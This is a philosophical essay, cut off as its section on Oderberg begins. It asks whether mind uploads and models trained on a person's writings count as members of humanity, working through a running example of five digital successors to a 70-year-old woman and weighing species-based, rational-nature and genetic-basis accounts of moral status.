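# Whether Uploads and Other Digital Minds Made from Human Beings Are Still Members of Humanity

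## The question and the cases it covers

Mind uploading is the proposed copying or transfer of a human mind into a computer. The method researchers discuss most is whole-brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the workings of one particular brain closely enough to reproduce its mental life or behaviour. An upload is a whole-brain emulation of a particular human being, whether or not that person survives in it. Nobody has built one. Person-trained models, which are much cheaper to make, do exist. A person-trained model is an AI model that a developer has trained or prompted on someone's words, recordings or answers so that it behaves like that person, without any scan of the brain.

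Most discussion of uploads is about whether they would be conscious and whether the original person would survive. Whether an upload would still belong to humanity, and so have whatever standing belongs to human beings as such, is a separate question. It matters because people claim human rights simply on the ground that they are human. If the upload of a dead woman is a member of humanity, whoever deletes it may have killed a human being. If it is not, it may still deserve protection, but on some ground other than being human.

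### Mara and her five successors

Take Mara, who is 70. She might come to have a digital successor in any of these ways:

- (a) Surgeons replace her neurons one by one with electronic parts that do the same job, until no living neuron remains.
- (b) A scanner destroys her brain in the course of recording it, and a computer runs the scan.
- (c) A scanner records her brain without harming her, and a computer runs the copy while she goes on living.
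- (d) The scan comes out incomplete. Engineers fill the gaps with averages from other people's brains and run the result.
- (e) A company trains a language model on her letters and recordings. Nobody scans her brain.

Case (b) is closest to how brain mapping works now. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how anatomists fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Scanners that leave a living brain unharmed are far too coarse for case (c). Functional MRI, for instance, averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time.

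Case (d) resembles a thought experiment in Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) about an emulation named Emma. Many of Emma's initial settings are averages over the brains of thousands of volunteers, and Emma starts out incoherent, becoming a working mind only after a very long course of correction. Emma could not be a copy of any one person. Mara's successor falls somewhere between Emma and a complete upload, depending on how much of the scan succeeded.

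Case (e) differs more deeply from the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which gives the same outputs as the original system by any means, from an emulation, which gives them by reproducing the original's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is nearly Mara's: a language model trained on a diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

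### Four questions that come apart

Four questions apply to each successor. Is it a human organism, meaning a living animal of the species *Homo sapiens*? Is it a person, meaning a being with self-awareness and reason, whatever it is made of? Is it numerically identical to Mara, meaning the same individual rather than someone exactly like her? And is it a member of humanity, the group or kind to whose members we owe human standing? In ordinary life, the same woman is a human animal, a person, Mara, and a member of humanity, so people have little practice separating the four questions.

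However, being a human organism, being a person and being Mara don't always go together. A newborn is a human organism but not yet a person, while an intelligent alien would be a person but not a human organism. Mara's daughter is a human organism and her neighbour is a person, but neither is Mara. Readers of Kafka's *Metamorphosis* have little trouble accepting that the insect in the bed is Gregor Samsa, although it is no longer a human animal. And if advanced dementia took away Mara's self-awareness and reason, she would no longer be a person in this sense, but her family would still say that she was Mara.

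Membership in humanity is harder to separate from the others because people disagree about what defines it, but ordinary judgements about cases help. The newborn belongs to humanity before it is a person, and the alien does not belong however clever it is. Every stranger in the street belongs without being Mara, and a reader can accept that the insect is Gregor and still wonder whether he belongs to humanity. Membership is closest to species, but the two may still differ. Many biologists put Neanderthals in a species of their own, yet if a living Neanderthal child turned up, plenty of people would call it human, and not just out of courtesy.

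People arguing about uploads often answer one of these questions and treat the answer as settling another. "It's only a copy" is a reason to deny that the successor in case (c) is Mara, but not that it is human, since a child is human without being either of its parents. "It's made of silicon" counts against its being a human organism but doesn't settle the other questions. "It thinks and feels just as she did" supports calling it a person, but that doesn't show it is human, since the alien is also a person.

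### Moral status and kinds

A being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake. A dog has moral status because kicking it wrongs the dog itself, while kicking a car wrongs at most the car's owner. Bradley and Saad call a being with moral status a "moral patient". Most people act as though status comes in degrees. They give a mouse some consideration but accept experiments on it that they would never accept on a child. Full moral status is the standing people ordinarily give every human being, and it includes strong protection against being killed or used. It is also usually understood to be equal, so a brilliant adult has no more of it than a dull one.

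Nearly everyone finds it unacceptable to say that newborns and some people with severe cognitive impairment lack full moral status, or that some of them rank no higher than a pig or a dog with similar abilities. Yet this follows if full status requires being able now to plan a life, think of oneself as the same being over time, and act for reasons. These abilities are an obvious basis for full status because they would explain why Mara ranks above a mouse, but newborns have none of them, and some people with severe cognitive impairment never will.

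An appeal to potential covers a newborn, who will come to reason if all goes well, but not someone with a severe lifelong impairment, who never will. Philosophers devised kind-based accounts to cover both. On these accounts, a being's moral status comes from the kind of thing it is, not from its current abilities. Human beings are, as a kind, creatures that reason, so the newborn and the impaired adult have full moral status, as Mara does, because they are human. Defenders need to explain to critics why the way we ought to treat a being should depend at all on the abilities of others of its kind.

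Uploads raise a further difficulty that infants did not. An infant is human by species, by parentage and by sharing in a nature that includes reason, so nobody needed to say which of these makes it a member of humanity. An upload, unlike an infant, may have every ability that Mara had, but its membership is in doubt. A theory meant to include vulnerable human beings could therefore exclude a lucid and articulate upload, depending on how the theory's defenders define the kind.

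The lucid upload could have full moral status even if it does not belong to the human kind, provided that present abilities are sufficient for that status, though not necessary. The successor in case (d) could not qualify this way if the gap-filling went badly and left an emulation that cannot reason. On a kind-based account, a woman with the same impairment would have full moral status, but the damaged emulation would have it only if it belonged to the kind.

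This report assumes, for the sake of argument, that emulations could be conscious, meaning that there could be something it is like to be one. This is a large assumption, because some philosophers think that only living things can be conscious, and no experiment has settled the matter. Bradley and Saad stipulate something similar in their story, where the science of the day strongly suggests that a perfect emulation would have experiences corresponding to those of its biological counterpart.

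The main positions depend on the concession to very different degrees. If humanity is a biological species, a being that runs on a computer falls outside it whether or not it is conscious. If standing depends on being a person or having a rational nature, the concession matters a good deal, because a machine that gave all of Mara's answers without being conscious would have a weak claim to either. If membership has no moral importance and only a being's own capacities count, nearly everything depends on the concession. If humanity is a line of descent, the concession matters to an intermediate degree, since an unconscious machine might in principle count as a descendant, though it is hard to see what anyone could owe it for its own sake. These conclusions do not automatically apply to case (e), where the developer has copied Mara's output and not the working of her brain.

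### How far the technology has come

Researchers have complete maps of neural wiring, known as connectomes, only for small animals. In September 2026 Google, the Janelia research campus and their collaborators published a map of the entire central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it "the largest brain map to date". The table covers the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed in 2025.

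| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped synapse by synapse | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, in about ten maps | Models with simulated bodies reproduce basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly, adult | About 140,000 in the brain, 166,000 with the nerve cord | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord | Whole-brain models predict responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
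| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished in 2025 | Mostly models of single circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Models of pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Human-sized networks with estimated wiring |

A map is still some way from an emulation, as work on the fly shows. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a female fly's connectome into a running model of more than 127,000 neurons. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties, set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and fitted a single number to scale all the connections. The 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, which Shiu co-wrote, reports that the model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. In March 2026 a San Francisco company,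 Eon Systems, connected a replica of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) adds that this fly cannot form a memory, because the model has no rules for changing its connections. On Zanichelli and colleagues' scale from pure simulation to full emulation, a network with fixed connections is at the simulation end in that respect, however accurate its wiring.

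The male fly map prompted many hobbyist demonstrations, including a virtual fly that played the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at those with available source code and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it and how the cells behave electrically. Mineault also points out that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring drives what they do, whereas learning drives much of the function of mammalian cortex. A model with generic settings may therefore work quite well for a fly, but an emulation of Mara has to reproduce what sets her apart from other people, much of which she learned.

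Human emulation is much further off. Researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, but the first release included only 104 cells, out of roughly 16,000, that experts had fully checked. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that storing a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Imaging it within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. One team has run a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain contains, but the team estimated the connections from coarse brain scans, and the network ran at least 65 times slower than real time. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect that it will never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain. If they're right, anyone emulating Mara would have to infer how her neurons behave largely from their structure, which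 nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Bradley and Saad think that detailed human emulations may be decades away, if they ever come, but that AI could speed up the research considerably.

Only case (e) is feasible today. ChinaTechNews' *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), a repost of an October survey by MIT Technology Review, includes "mindclones", which the futurist Martine Rothblatt proposed in a 2014 book. The entry lists the goal as conscious software avatars and the current status as "Available in unconscious formats".

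## The view that humanity is a biological species

On the simplest account, the zoological one, humanity consists of all members of the species *Homo sapiens*. Some statutes name the species. Only organisms belong to biological species, and an upload is not an organism, because it is a program running on a computer and doesn't feed, grow or repair itself as a living thing does. On this account, an upload is therefore not human, however closely its thoughts and feelings match those of the person it came from.

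The account has several strengths. It includes newborns and severely impaired adults regardless of their abilities, and it excludes intelligent aliens. It also provides no basis for ranking human beings by ability. Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some people could not deliberate and plan ahead. Later apologists appealed to theories of racial difference that had no evidence behind them, as *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) recounts. If only species counts, such claims would be irrelevant even if they were true.

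The philosopher Eric Olson, who holds that each of us is an animal, argues that better technology would not help, because an animal is a material thing and a scan transfers only information. Scanning a load of bricks and sending the file to Australia would not move the bricks there. In case (b), the animal likewise stays behind with a ruined brain, and whatever starts up in the computer is something else.

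All this assumes that an upload could not belong to the species in some less obvious way. Whether that is right depends on what makes something a member of a species, and biologists disagree about that.

### Three accounts of species

Biologists have over twenty definitions of "species", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*. Most do not define a species by features that all its members have and nothing else has, because evolution makes such features very unlikely. Mutation can remove any trait from some future member, and related species inherit many of the same genes. *Historical biological essentialism* (Devitt 2018) describes, and rejects, a consensus that membership depends wholly on an organism's relations, particularly its history. If the consensus is right, an upload's resemblance to Mara matters less than its connection to her and to other human beings.

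The biological species concept defines a species as a group of organisms that can interbreed and produce fertile offspring. An upload has no eggs or sperm, but that alone does not exclude it, because the test applies to populations. An individual who cannot breed, such as a 70-year-old woman, still belongs if she was born into a population whose members do, so an individual's membership depends on descent. A well-known problem with the concept is that asexual organisms, the majority of life on Earth, do not form species under it. Uploads that multiplied by copying themselves, as bacteria do, would not form a species either.

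The phylogenetic species concept defines a species as a group of organisms with a common and unique ancestry, which makes it a branch of the tree of descent. An upload has a better claim to being human under this concept. It comes from Mara, who came from her parents, and it resembles her because of what she was like. Whether it belongs to the human branch depends on whether copying is the kind of descent that forms branches.

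A third account holds that a species is a single individual and that organisms are its parts. Michael Ghiselin argued for this in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974). "*Homo sapiens*" is then a proper name, like "France", and Mara is part of what it names, much as a cell is part of her. Hull's *A Matter of Individuality* (1978) defended the same view by appeal to evolution. Natural selection can spread a trait through a species only if parents pass the trait on, so the generations must be causally connected, which gives the species a particular place in history. By contrast, any atom with the right atomic number is gold, wherever it is found. *What is an individual*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, imagines creatures on the planet Arcturus V who are biologically identical to us. On Hull's view they are not *Homo sapiens*, because they are not part of our lineage. The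 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to family membership, since a boy's best friend may look exactly like him without being his parents' child.

An upload could therefore match Mara perfectly without belonging to her species. It is causally connected to her, but so is her photograph, and membership requires the kind of connection that holds a species together. Ghiselin defined species as the most extensive units whose parts compete with one another to reproduce. An upload might compete with people for jobs or electricity, but it doesn't compete with them to reproduce, because it neither contributes genes to the next generation nor displaces anyone else's.

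Views that depart from the consensus give little more support to counting uploads as members of the species. Devitt thinks a species has an essence made up at least partly of the inner properties that cause its members' typical traits. In human beings these presumably include genes and embryonic development, and an upload has neither. The philosopher Richard Boyd treats a species as a cluster of stable similarities together with the mechanisms that maintain them, such as interbreeding and shared development. An upload would have many of the psychological similarities, but they would come from an engineer's copying rather than from those mechanisms.

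### Whether scanning and copying is reproduction

Descent remains the best argument for counting uploads as human. A child is human because it comes from human beings, and an upload comes from a human being too. To exclude uploads, a defender of the species view needs to say what a child gets from its parents that an upload does not get from the person it was made from.

The philosopher of biology James Griesemer defines reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity" (quoted in Godfrey-Smith 2009, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*). A propagule is the piece of the parent from which the offspring starts, such as a seed. On this definition, some of the offspring's material parts must once have been parts of the parent, and those parts must enable the offspring to develop into something that can itself reproduce.

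Piotrowska (2017), in *Is 'Assisted Reproduction' Reproduction?*, illustrates both requirements with a sheet of paper. Even an exact photocopy contains no paper from the original, so it isn't the original's offspring. If someone cuts the sheet in half, the piece cut off is made of the original's matter, but it can't develop into anything that will do the same.

Cases (b) and (c) fail for the same reason as the photocopy. The scanner passes on a description of Mara's brain, and the computer contains nothing that was ever part of her. Even if a recycler worked some of her carbon into the casing, that carbon would not help the upload develop. *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance* (Griesemer 2000) distinguishes between things that develop from material that reproduces, as a body develops from its cells, and things that an animal builds out of lasting materials, as a turtle builds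 a nest from beach sand. By that distinction, an upload is much more like the nest.

Griesemer's second requirement for reproduction is too strict for a species theorist. It implies, as Piotrowska accepts, that a horse and a donkey have not reproduced when they produce a mule, and that the parents of an infertile child have not reproduced either. But an infertile child is plainly human. So the species theorist can use the requirement of material overlap as a test of membership, but not the whole definition.

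Case (a) is harder. Each operation leaves nearly all of Mara's brain as it was, but the finished brain contains none of its original matter. Replacement alone can't be the whole problem, because living bodies also replace most of their matter over time. For Olson, the difference is how the new matter gets in. A bullet lodged in a man's shoulder is inside the animal but not part of it, because it is never involved in growth, metabolism or repair. The same is true of a prosthetic arm, and presumably of an electronic neuron. On this view, each operation makes the animal slightly smaller and puts a device where the removed part was, so the surgeons never turn a human animal into an electronic one.

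But these surgeons replace only neurons. If the electronics keep Mara's heart and lungs going, the rest of her body is still alive, and a patient with a pacemaker is still a member of the species. So a human organism probably still exists, although the thinking happens in a device that is not part of it. If the surgeons then replaced everything else, Olson thinks that the animal would eventually die and that the remaining machine would never have been an animal.

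Godfrey-Smith agrees that many kinds of reproduction involve material overlap but denies that reproduction requires it. The main counterexample is retroviruses, such as HIV, which carry their genes as RNA. When a retrovirus infects a cell, it causes the cell to copy those genes into the cell's own DNA. The cell then transcribes them back into RNA and makes the proteins for a new virus's coat. Because the cell supplies the matter, nothing in the new virus was in the old one, apart from accidental recycling. Yet retroviruses clearly have parents and offspring. Small variations pass reliably from parent to offspring, and the viruses evolve. Godfrey-Smith calls this "formal reproduction" because the parent determines the offspring's form without contributing matter. Some mobile stretches of DNA in the human genome multiply in a similar way.

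If formal reproduction is real reproduction, an upload can't be excluded just because it shares no matter with the original person. Its need for scanners and engineers doesn't exclude it either, because a retrovirus depends just as heavily on its host's machinery. Godfrey-Smith allows that the basic criteria for reproduction could apply to things that are not biological. Those criteria are that a new individual comes into existence, that particular earlier individuals are mainly responsible for it, and that it is of the same kind as they are. An upload meets the first two, and the dispute is over whether it meets the third.

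Griesemer (2013), in *Scaffolded Development*, defends the material requirement against this example. He argues that the material relations between one HIV particle and the next are far too complex to capture with a simple division into material and formal reproduction. If so, HIV may not be a counterexample. No known animal reproduces formally, and a species theorist could also point out that all of Godfrey-Smith's examples occur below the level of cells and organisms and depend on other things that reproduce in the ordinary way.

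That last point is true but may not prove much. Godfrey-Smith claims that nothing in the logic of evolution requires material overlap, however usual it may be. Piotrowska, who keeps the material requirement, reasons similarly against some bioethicists' view that genetic parenthood requires a reshuffling of genes, as happens in sexual reproduction. She replies that reshuffling is typical of human beings but not essential to them, since species change over time. One could say the same of passing on matter.

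A better defence of the species view is based on what the copy inherits. A new retrovirus inherits the genes that made the old one and can do whatever the old one did, whereas Mara's upload inherits her memories and character but nothing that could grow another human body. If uploads copied themselves with small changes, they might well evolve, but separately, without exchanging genes with the human population. Scanning would therefore start, at most, a new lineage with a human ancestor. Some philosophers would count that lineage as part of humanity, but they define humanity by a line of descent that can continue outside biology, so they do not hold the species view.

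### HeLa cells

Even entirely biological descent from a human being is not enough to make something a member of humanity. In 1951 doctors took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour. Laboratories around the world still grow the descendants of those cells, known as HeLa cells, which seem able to divide without limit. They have a human genome, although it is badly rearranged and includes extra chromosomes.

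HeLa cells pass the test that uploads fail. Each one descends from Henrietta Lacks through an unbroken series of cell divisions, in which every mother cell's matter passes to its daughters. They can also grow and divide again. But nobody thinks that a technician who throws out a flask of millions of HeLa cells has killed even one human being.

In 1991 the biologists Leigh Van Valen and Virginia Maiorana proposed classifying HeLa cells as a new species, *Helacyton gartleri*, arguing that they live independently, have their own ecological niche and differ from human beings in their chromosomes. Most biologists have not adopted the name and still treat HeLa as a line of human cells. If HeLa is a new species, then descent from a human being can lead out of *Homo sapiens*. If it is only human tissue, then something can belong to the human lineage and have human DNA without being a human being.

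On the species view, a HeLa cell isn't a member of humanity because it lacks the organisation of a whole human animal. It descends from other cells by a different process from the one by which human beings produce new human beings. An upload also lacks the organisation of a whole human animal. Someone might object that what matters is that a flask of HeLa cells has no mind, whereas an upload would have one. That may be why nobody mourns the flask, but a defender of the species view can't make having a mind a test of membership, because the test would also exclude a baby born without the capacity for consciousness.

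### A child from a stored genome

Material descent may not be necessary either. Suppose Mara's upload stores her genome in a file. A hundred years later, a laboratory synthesises DNA from the file and puts it into an egg cell, and a surrogate gives birth to a girl. Nobody has made a human child this way, but the first step has been done in bacteria. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute assembled a bacterial genome from synthetic DNA, using a sequence stored on a computer, and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell then divided under the control of the new genome.

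The girl would be an ordinary baby who would grow, catch colds, and as an adult be able to have children with other people, so the interbreeding account easily includes her. Her descent from Mara is less clear. Piotrowska discusses Kenneth Alpern's example of a baby in the street who happens to have your exact genes. The baby is not your child, because sharing a genetic sequence is not enough. The philosopher Avery Kolers explains this by distinguishing gene types, which are sequences, from gene tokens, which are actual pieces of DNA. A parent has to pass on tokens. The girl has none of Mara's tokens, but unlike the baby in the street, she has the same types as Mara because Mara had them.

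A species theorist who thinks descent requires matter to pass from parent to child can still appeal to the egg, which came from a woman and contained her mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy and carry a little DNA. Piotrowska thinks that on Griesemer's account even someone who donates only mitochondria will probably count as a parent. So the girl enters the human lineage through the egg donor, if not through Mara. This link would be gone if the laboratory also built the egg from raw chemicals. The surrogate wouldn't restore it, because on Piotrowska's account a woman who carries a pregnancy is a genetic parent only if parts of her become parts of the child.

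The girl now has no material ancestor of the relevant kind. If material overlap is necessary for membership, she is not a member of *Homo sapiens*, though no doctor could tell her apart from her classmates. It is very hard to believe that she isn't human. Defenders of the species view have two ways to include her.

- They could accept descent by information, so that the human line runs from Mara through the file to the girl. They could then no longer object to an upload on the ground that copying information is never descent. They would have to rely entirely on the other half of their argument, that the girl is an organism and the upload is not.
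- They could drop descent and ask only for a living body of the human type. Then the people of Arcturus V would be human too, contrary to Ghiselin and Hull.

The first option seems better, since it keeps the connection to history and still excludes uploads. But it raises the odd possibility that the upload is itself a generation in the human line, between Mara and the girl. Some species do alternate between very different forms. Godfrey-Smith describes how ferns release spores that grow into small, flat, heart-shaped plants, which produce the gametes from which the next ferns grow. Both forms belong to the same species. However, the small plant makes the gametes out of its own living cells, whereas the upload only keeps a file, as a memory stick could, and nobody would count a memory stick as a generation.

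### Verdicts on the five successors

The table gives the species view's verdicts, assuming that a member of humanity must be a living human organism.

| Successor | What the species view finds | Human? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Neurons replaced one by one | A living human body around a device that is not part of it | Yes, while the body lives. No, if surgeons replace the body too |
| (b) Destructive scan | A dead animal and a program | No |
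| (c) Harmless scan | Mara, still alive, and a program | Mara is, the copy is not |
| (d) Incomplete scan | A program with features from several people and matter from none | No |
| (e) Model trained on her letters | A program that copies her output | No |

On this view, neither a perfect upload nor a chatbot trained on Mara's letters is a member of humanity, because neither is an animal. Grouping them together is unobjectionable as zoology, but it seems much too coarse as a guide to how anyone should treat them.

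### Why species should matter morally

Species boundaries depend on who breeds with whom and who descended from whom. It is unclear why these facts should decide whether it is wrong to kill something. Critics call the preference for one's own species "speciesism" and compare it to racism and sexism.

*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* supports the point with an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a chimpanzee acquires the mental abilities of a ten-year-old child, perhaps through gene editing. Intuitively, this "superchimp" should have the same moral status as a ten-year-old, but it can't if full moral status requires belonging to a species whose ordinary members have such abilities. Mara's upload is a similar case, with the mental abilities of an adult woman but no species.

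The boundaries of a species are also vague, because new species usually form gradually and some organisms along the way belong to no species in particular. Whether an individual counts as a member can also depend on how species are defined. Neanderthals interbred with our ancestors, so a biologist who defines species by interbreeding has some reason to include a living Neanderthal child in our species, while one who defines them by separate ancestry may well exclude her. Her right not to be killed surely wouldn't depend on which definition biologists use.

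The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for human beings. He argued that racists and sexists have no good answer when asked what being white or being a woman has to do with the matter at hand, whereas "it's a human being" does give us a reason. Julian Savulescu replied that it may seem so only because we are human, and that a white supremacist might find "he's white" just as compelling.

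One could say instead that the species is like a very large family. A mother may save her own child before a stranger's without thinking hers is worth more, and perhaps human beings may favour one another in the same way. This makes some partiality towards human beings more reasonable than Savulescu's comparison suggests. But it does not explain full moral status, which everyone is supposed to respect. An alien who killed a human newborn for fun would do something terribly wrong, even though the two were not related.

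Defenders of the species view can best reply by claiming only that belonging to *Homo sapiens* is sufficient for full moral status, not that it is necessary. Most philosophers who appeal to species probably hold this view, according to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*. They base the status of the species on the abilities of its ordinary adults, and accept that another species with such abilities would have the same status. Newborns would still be protected, and the superchimp and a lucid upload could have full status too if individuals can also qualify by their own abilities. But this version explains moral status mostly by abilities, and defenders have to say why species is the right way to group the beings that benefit from those abilities.

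On this more modest version, deleting Mara's upload can be wrong even if the upload is not human. However, this version does not protect a damaged emulation that cannot reason.

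## The view that humanity is a kind with a rational nature

A tradition much older than modern biology defines human beings as rational animals. Philosophers who follow it agree with the species view that newborns and impaired adults have full moral status because of what they are, but they think genes and breeding populations matter only as signs of a deeper nature. An upload, which has no genes but may reason as well as Mara did, might therefore count as human. However, these philosophers disagree about what a rational nature involves, and so about whether Mara's successors have one.

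### The substance view

A substance, in the sense that matters here, is a thing that exists in its own right and remains the same thing while its features change. Mara is a substance, but her suntan and her knowledge of French are not. In the sixth century the Roman philosopher Boethius defined a person as an individual substance of a rational nature. Lee and George (2008), in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, accept that definition and defend what philosophers call the substance view. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

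1. Something must separate the beings we may not kill or use from the wheat, trees and bacteria that we may. It is either a feature that comes in degrees, such as intelligence or the capacity to suffer, or the nature that makes a thing what it is.
2. A feature that comes in degrees would make people unequal. If a person ranks above a baboon because of having richer interests, a creative genius ranks above an average person for the same reason.
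3. So status must come from a thing's nature, which the thing has either completely or not at all.
4. The nature that counts is a rational one, which includes natural capacities for conceptual thought and free choice. When Mara sees that health or friendship is worth pursuing, she sees that it is worth pursuing for anyone relevantly like her. Age and looks don't make someone relevantly like her, but being able to shape a life by reasons does.
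5. Every human being has this nature from the beginning of life, even if immaturity or illness prevents its use. So every human being has full and equal status.

The last step uses "capacity" in an extended sense. Lee (2017), in *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject*, gives the example of Jane, a student who could run a marathon after eight or ten weeks of training. She can't run one today, but she has what Lee calls a radical capacity to do so, meaning one rooted in what she is. An embryo has a radical capacity to reason because it is developing itself into something that reasons. Lee also imagines a coma patient whose disease has wiped out every memory and skill. The patient will recover, but will have to learn to walk and talk again. Lee holds that killing the patient would be wrong, although nothing of the earlier mind survives.

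The coma case is a good objection to the view that status requires present or past self-awareness. But it doesn't establish that natures matter, because the future that the patient would lose could also explain the wrong. An opponent can also resist the second step by appealing to a threshold. John Rawls suggested that people with a minimum capacity for moral life are equal in the way that all points inside a circle are equally inside it. Lee answers that any threshold is an arbitrary point in a continuous development.

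Lee rejects the usual kind-based argument, which appeals to what typical human beings can do. He says that whatever gives a severely impaired infant rights must be something the infant itself has. He therefore has to claim that even infants with anencephaly, who are born without most of the brain, have a radical capacity to reason. He argues that such an infant started life with a complete programme for growing a brain, that something blocked it, and that surgeons may one day be able to remove the block. The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Don Marquis deny that these infants have any such capacity. Lee does set a limit, arguing that a body on a ventilator after total brain death is no longer a human being because it has no brain and cannot grow one.

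### Whether an upload is a substance

Lee and George would give rational extraterrestrials the same status as human beings, so an upload's lack of a human body doesn't directly exclude it from that status. But the upload has to be a substance with a rational nature.

Aristotelians contrast substances with artefacts, which people put together from parts for some purpose. In an example Aristotle took from the sophist Antiphon, if you planted a wooden bed and something grew, it would be a tree, because the bed is only wood that a carpenter has arranged. A computer running Mara's upload seems similar to the bed. Its transistors work the same way whether the machine is running Mara or a spreadsheet, and nothing in it grows or repairs itself in order to think.

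The upload can't be called an artefact just because it came from a laboratory, since the girl grown from a stored genome also came from one and is clearly a substance. The reason would have to be that the girl's parts live and work for the whole, while computer chips do not. But the boundary is not sharp, and Lee and George themselves concede that among non-living things it is hard to tell basic entities from mere collections.

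If emulations can be conscious, an upload is harder to call an artefact. If an upload is afraid of being switched off, then somebody is afraid, and on the substance view fear has to belong to a substance. A defender of the view could say that a conscious upload would be a new substance, but most would probably deny that an upload could ever be conscious.

Lee and George also explain that, because of Boethius's word "individual", a nature that many things share is not a person. Many computers can run the same program at once, so on their definition Mara's scan file could not be a person. At most, a particular running upload could be one.

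Lee and George's idea of free choice is a more serious obstacle. They hold that when Mara chooses freely, nothing that came before, including her character and heredity, fully determines what she chooses. But an ordinary program's state and inputs fully determine its output. Adding a random number generator wouldn't help, since they hold that the chooser, not chance, must settle the choice. They also refer to a non-material aspect of human beings, which no scanner could record. They don't discuss uploads, but these commitments imply that an upload would lack a rational nature however well it argued.

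A successful upload would count against Lee and George's view of Mara. If a deterministic program kept making the choices that everyone who knew her expected, that would be some evidence that her brain had determined her choices too. They could reply that no such emulation will ever work, but their case for excluding uploads would then depend partly on a prediction about engineering.

In case (a), the answer depends on whether the electronics become part of Mara. Olson thought they could not. S. Matthew Liao disagrees, arguing in *Twinning, Inorganic Replacement, and the Organism View* (2009) that someone can accept Olson's claim that we are organisms and still think we could survive having our organic parts replaced with inorganic ones. By contrast, Tollefsen argues in *Brain Death and Irreplaceable Parts* (2016) that no human organism can survive losing its brain. Tollefsen's subject is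 brain death, where nothing takes over the brain's work, so the argument may not apply to Mara. If it does, she died at some point during the operations.

Lee's remarks on brain death suggest a similar result. If the electronics are not part of Mara, her living body has no brain and cannot grow one, so by his reasoning it is not a human being. The species view, by contrast, counted that body as human for as long as it lived. If the electronics are part of her, she is still a rational animal and has lost nothing that matters to her status.

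### Liao's physical basis for moral agency

Liao (2010), in *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, tries to include all human beings among those with rights, without favouring a species. On this account, a being has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the genes from which the ability to act morally develops. Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, stresses that the being need not be a moral agent, have the potential to become one, or belong to a species whose normal members are moral agents. But the genes must be active and work together in the right way.

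On Liao's view, Mara's upload need not have lost its rights along with her genome. Grau notes that Liao doesn't think it matters that the basis for rights is genetic, and accepts that something non-organic and "functionally similar" would do. Rainbolt (2016), in *The Right to Be Loved*, a review of Liao's book of the same name, likewise explains that "genetic" is shorthand for "physical" and that an alien without genes could qualify.

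Whether an upload has such a basis is unclear. Genes guide the development of something that isn't yet a moral agent into one. An upload doesn't need that development, because it starts with the structure of an adult brain. If that structure counts as the basis, a running upload has rights, but if the basis has to guide development, the upload lacks it. Liao offers the basis only as a sufficient condition for having rights, so a lucid upload could still qualify in another way, most obviously by being a moral agent.

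The unclarity matters more for a scan that nobody has run. Rainbolt objects that Liao never says how closely the basis for agency must be connected to actual agency. A stillborn infant with normal genes might then have rights, since future technology could probably produce a moral agent from those genes. An unrun scan of Mara is in much the same position. Liao could exclude the scan by requiring the basis to be active, but that might also exclude an upload paused overnight.

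Grau's main objections to Liao's account use cases of permanent damage. He imagines a girl, Betsy, whom radiation has left unable ever to become a moral agent. Her doctors first say that none of the damaged genes is for moral agency, then call back to say that one is. Nothing about Betsy has changed, but on Liao's account her parents now have reason to doubt that she has rights. Grau also imagines a lawnmower that has all the hardware and software needed to count as a basis for moral agency, but is permanently damaged and can never feel or think anything. On Liao's account, the lawnmower has rights and ranks above a great ape. Grau concludes that we value such a basis only for what it normally produces.

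Liao (2012) replies in *The Genetic Account of Moral Status* that these objections do not undermine the account. They become harder to dismiss once emulations are possible, because the lawnmower example is fanciful but engineers might build a machine that contained most of a human mind's structure and could not think.

Liao also separates having rights from having human rights. Liao takes human rights to be rights to what human beings as such need to pursue a good life, including close relationships, knowledge and biological parenthood. Rainbolt points out that Spock, the Vulcan from *Star Trek*, could not have human rights on this account. Mara's upload could easily be in the same position. It might want friendship and knowledge as much as she did and have a right not to be killed, but still have no *human* rights. Rainbolt finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of Liao's theory, which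 Liao deliberately made independent of human biology.

### Oderberg on rational animals

Liao's account might give an upload rights without making it human. Oderberg (2014) would count many strange beings as fully human. In *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?*, he argues that it is impossible to create a new species superior to our own, as some transhumanists hope to do.

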